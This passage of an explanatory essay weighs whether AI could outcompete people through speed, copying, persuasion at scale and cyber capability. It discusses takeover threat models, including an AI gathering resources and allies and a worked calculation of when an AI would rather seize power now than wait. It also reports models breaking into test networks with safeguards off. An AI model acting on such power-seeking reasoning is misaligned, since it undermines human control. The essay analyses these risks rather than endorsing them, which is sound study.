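| Recognising faces | Strong for familiar people, weak for strangers | Small for friends, large for strangers | At least level on good photographs, far ahead at searching millions of them | Yes, easily |
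| Tracking relationships | Probably strong | Unknown | Far more storage, but no direct test of skill | Records yes, trust no |
| Reading people | Strong | Moderate for spotting lies from visible signs | Ahead of unaided people on written lies, but barely ahead of people with a good procedure | Yes, given data on each person |
| Persuasion | Strong in person, none for typing to strangers | Large in typed conversation, unknown face to face | Ahead at full speed, about level at human speed | Yes, if people will listen |
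| Judgement under uncertainty | Strong for everyday choices | Large on formal problems, smaller given limited time | Ahead where it can calculate, mixed elsewhere | Yes, along with its biases |
| Forecasting | Weak beyond the near future | Large for most people, unknown for the best | About level on short-term questions | Yes, but copies share errors |
| Learning from limited experience | Strong for language, none for Go | Unknown | Behind on language and Go, about level on some new games | Yes, once one system has learned |

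People come closest to the best possible performance on tasks that resemble what evolution selected for, such as recognising friends. A fairly small change to the task can leave people far below that level, as with photographs of strangers or typed arguments.

Forecasting and language learning don't fit this pattern well. Evolution hardly selected for predicting elections, yet AI is only about level with the best human forecasters. Children learn language from far fewer words than machines do, though nobody knows how close children come to learning it optimally. AI's lead therefore depends on both how much room evolution left for improvement and how well engineers have solved the problem.

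We also can't infer from strong selection for an ability how much an AI would gain by surpassing humans at it. A huge improvement at Go only helps an AI win games of Go, but running many copies of an AI can multiply the effect of a small improvement in persuasion or forecasting.

### Better methods, more speed and more copies

In his 2012 survey of the advantages of digital minds, Sotala separates better algorithms from faster hardware, copying and better coordination. The argument from evolution concerns only the algorithms.

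Better algorithms can still matter a great deal. Sotala cites a production-planning benchmark that computers solved about 43 million times as fast in 2003 as in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000. But evolution didn't prepare humans for production planning, so the benchmark doesn't show that similar gains are available in recognising faces or reading moods.

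Speed helps even when two minds think in exactly the same way. If one runs 10 per cent faster, it gains more than a month of thinking time on the other each year, which matters most when the first to act wins.

A human worker takes about two decades to raise and train. A digital mind can start work as soon as somebody copies it onto suitable hardware, and if its skills come in separate modules, it can pass them to other minds without teaching. However, copies can't always finish one job faster. If workers can share a fraction f of a job among n of them, Amdahl's law gives the speed-up as

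1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If a thousand copies of an AI can share 90 per cent of a job, they finish it just under ten times as fast as one copy would, because the remaining tenth takes as long as before. Copying helps more when the work consists of separate jobs. For example, a thousand copies can each talk to a different voter at the same time, but copies doing research may all have to wait for the same experiment.

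Coordination could also favour machines. The economist Mancur Olson showed that large groups of self-interested people struggle to achieve even a shared goal, because each person gains by leaving the work to others. Copies of one AI might have the same goal and no interest in their own survival, in which case they would not need supervisors to stop them shirking. But identical copies also have the same weaknesses, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the rest. Human players, for example, could reuse the tactic that beat strong Go programs.

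### How scale can outweigh skill

Suppose, for illustration, that a canvasser talks to 30 people a day and persuades 3 per cent of them, while an AI system talks to a million a day and persuades 4 per cent. On average, the canvasser persuades 0.9 people a day and the system 40,000. Skill contributes a factor of about 1.33 to this difference, and scale a factor of about 33,000.

Even if the system persuaded only 2 per cent of the people it talked to, a lower rate than the canvasser's, it would persuade 20,000 people a day. Evidence that human persuaders are near-optimal would therefore give little reason to think people are safe from it.

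The example assumes that a million people will listen, which may be the hardest part. It also compares a machine with one person, although political parties and churches already have thousands of volunteers. An organisation could reach the same number of people with 33,000 canvassers, but it would have to recruit and pay them. Television can reach millions of people at a lower cost, but it can't answer each viewer's objections.

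Repetition can also make a small edge in forecasting valuable. A trader who is right 51 per cent of the time, on bets that each gain or lose £1, has little advantage on any single bet. Over 10,000 independent bets, however, the expected profit is £200 with a standard deviation of about £100, so the trader has roughly a 98 per cent chance of making money. In a real market, the profit would shrink as the trader's own bets moved prices and competitors copied the method.

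### Can people with AI tools keep up?

An AI that wanted power would have to compete with governments and companies that also have AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that an AI that outperforms the best individual workers may not outperform the best human groups using the best technology, which could include other AI systems that do what people want.

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman similarly compare two imagined firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and the other consisting entirely of AI. They class hacking, technology research and economic productivity as work for engineers, scientists and middle managers, whom leaders can employ, so an AI that excelled at such work might remain an employee. They also think AI tools could help people prove mathematically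 that important software is secure, which would make hacking harder for everyone.

Human history gives this argument some support. Science enormously increased what people could produce and measure, although their brains were much the same as hunter-gatherers' brains. Barak and Edelman suggest that Newton differed from Archimedes mainly in being born later, when there was more knowledge to build on. A single mind, however clever, has to compete with everyone who uses that accumulated knowledge.

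Carlsmith adds that an AI seeking power would need resources as well as skill, which might include computing power, money, or people willing to work for it. New weapons or faster chips could require laboratories and factories, which are hard to hide. Even a brilliant hacker may fail if defenders have improved as quickly.

People can count AI tools as part of their own strength only if those tools are reliable. If the most capable systems all had similar flaws in their goals, the defenders' AI might be no more trustworthy than the attacker's. Making a system safe may also make it slower or less capable, so careful organisations could fall behind careless ones. Copies of an AI may also coordinate better than the people trying to control them.

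People might also give an AI power voluntarily. Sotala describes a company whose AI only gives advice but has never been wrong. Managers who ignored the advice would risk their jobs, so the AI could end up making the decisions while humans remained officially in charge. This could happen because each step was profitable, without any manager intending to hand over control.

Carlsmith thinks people might well contain an AI that sought power. In 2021 he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5 per cent, and a year later he raised this to more than 10 per cent. He describes these numbers as unstable and subjective.

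### Does strategy reward intelligence?

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may far surpass people at processing information, but doubt that this would make it much better at long-term strategy. Like Neil Lawrence, they argue that distant events are too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. A chess player can work out every reply before sacrificing a queen, but a company or country has to deal with events that nobody could have planned for.

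Barak and Edelman's evidence includes the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. If quick processing of information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, around 3 standard deviations above average.

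This is fairly weak evidence about AI. Companies may choose leaders for their contacts or confidence, and medical schools select people who do well in tests. The scores also cover only the human range, so we can't tell from them how a mind far outside it would perform. Barak and Edelman reply that companies pay chief executives so much that they would probably have hired cleverer ones if being cleverer helped.

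They also think it is difficult to train AI for long-term goals. A system that receives a reward only at the end of a task learns little if most attempts fail along the way. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of failing, about 37 per cent of attempts get through 100 steps, but only 0.004 per cent get through 1,000. Trainers can reduce the problem by rewarding intermediate progress if they can recognise it, which is much easier for software than for a ten-year plan.

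However, an AI may not need an elaborate plan. Money, computing power and allies are useful for almost any goal, so a system could gather them without predicting how it would use them years later. It could also revise its plan every day, responding to events as they happen instead of predicting each one. Better judgement over a few weeks, repeated many times, might bring most of the benefit people expect from long-range foresight.

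A reader commenting on the essay also points out that an AI would need to find only one strategy that gave it a large advantage. General evidence that complicated plans seldom work can't rule out every exception.

Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI would gain much advantage in social manipulation, noting that intelligence is of limited use in persuading a dog to give up a bone or a child to give up a toy. The experiments on persuasion partly support them, since most of AI's effect on political opinions faded within months. But AI was still more persuasive than world-class debaters, so in typed conversation, greater capability continued to improve persuasion beyond the human level.

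### Rival AI systems

Several AI systems of similar ability might keep one another in check. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well at cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. A developer with a lead this short would have little time to use it before others caught up.

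But a shorter lead also gives more people access to dangerous skills. This may do little harm if defence is as easy as attack, but it makes a catastrophe more likely, even though nobody dominates the world, if one successful attacker can do more damage than many defenders can prevent.

Rivalry could also cause an AI to act sooner. Suppose a system would have a 20 per cent chance of success if it tried to seize power now, and a 60 per cent chance if it waited a year. If there is a 70 per cent chance that a rival will move first and make success impossible, waiting gives the system only an 18 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.6). It does better to act now, although it will probably fail. Sotala uses this kind of situation to show how AI systems could cause catastrophic damage without gaining a decisive advantage.

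AI systems that check one another do not necessarily protect people. Carlsmith points out that no single human or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little power over their own future. People could be in a similar position if several AI systems competed for control of the economy.

### Evidence on cyber operations

Hacking doesn't depend on any of the seven human skills, but it is one of the areas where AI has improved fastest. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, including one called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

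AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models broke into a test network without human help in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations.

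These runs lasted far longer than a game of chess, but they still fit Barak and Edelman's idea of a short-term task because the goal was clear and AISI could easily check whether a model had reached it. They are therefore better evidence of hacking skill than of long-term strategic skill.

Several features of the test made the attack easier than it might be in practice. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and there were no human defenders to notice the intrusion. One of the network's usual protections was off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most modern companies' networks, used no cloud services.

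The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) nevertheless titled its response *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, as saying that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or show that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

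AISI thinks the results understate what the models can do. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called them "a floor, not a ceiling" and said there was no evidence that progress would slow. The test took five months to build, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. But a success rate doesn't show how the models compare with the best human attackers, or whether attackers will gain more than defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

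### Evidence on AI research

Skill at AI research may matter more than any other skill because an AI could use it to improve all the rest. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". People now call this process recursive self-improvement.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much further improvement each gain in intelligence makes possible. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each neutron leads to fewer than one new neutron on average and grows if it leads to more than one.

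The delay between steps also affects how fast growth happens. The first man-made reactor to sustain a reaction, built in Chicago in 1942, reached a k of 1.0006. Its reaction doubled every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons arrived late. With the same k and no late neutrons, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that can improve itself by rewriting software could advance much faster than one that has to wait for new chip factories.

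Yudkowsky describes three ways AI progress could go. If each further gain takes exponentially more computing power, progress fizzles out. If AI adds to research much as more scientists would, growth speeds up but stays manageable. If the returns are large and quick, intelligence grows explosively. To support the last possibility, he notes that evolution didn't need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this argument is greatly oversimplified, and returns to natural selection may be a poor guide to returns in engineering.

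Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn the question into one that researchers could answer by measurement. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and computing power. In their basic model this happens when

a + (b × c) > 1

Here a is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when existing algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI. It is usually well below 1, because people tend to find the easiest ideas first. The second part is AI's contribution. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes AI c per cent more capable, and each 1 per cent gain in capability raises the rate of new improvements by b per cent.

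Suppose that a is 0.4, b is 0.5 and c is 0.8. The total is 0.8, so progress gradually slows unless people add more researchers or computers. If AI became twice as useful in research, b would be 1 and the total 1.2, and progress would speed up without such additions. But b could fall again if research had to wait for experiments, data or human decisions. Barak and Edelman argue that if better AI comes mainly from more computing power, then improving it will depend more on acquiring resources than on clever research.

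Cunningham and colleagues fitted their model to the available data in September 2026. They estimated that for AI progress to accelerate in a self-sustaining way, a one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual gain since the launch of coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software, at about 9 per cent per point. This suggests that no such acceleration was under way, though the figure had recently been increasing. They call the calculation rough and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

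AI is already speeding up some of the work of building AI, according to the laboratories' figures. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had in 2021–2025. Anthropic added that full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without help, had not yet happened and was not inevitable.

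METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of Anthropic in November. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including test scores for three unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's help with research caused about 80 per cent of the speed-up. The estimate mainly covers tasks that are easy to measure.

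Eight times as much code had thus come with only about twice the progress. The two figures cover different periods, and the amount of code does not measure its quality, but a gap would also arise if AI sped up only part of the research process. Linch (2026) therefore argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that research work itself must have sped up by far more than a factor of two. For example, if experiments took 30 per cent of the time and ran no faster than before, Amdahl's law implies that everything else would have to go 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

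Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report. Salvaggio (2026) also notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and was about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. These are good reasons for caution, though METR acknowledged the missing evidence and gave a wide range.

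Even if the pace of progress did double, that would not show that progress had become self-sustaining, because the pace could then stay at the new level. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as finding no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, and says a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. But this extrapolation assumes that AI's contribution will keep growing, which is the point in dispute.

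Better data could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.
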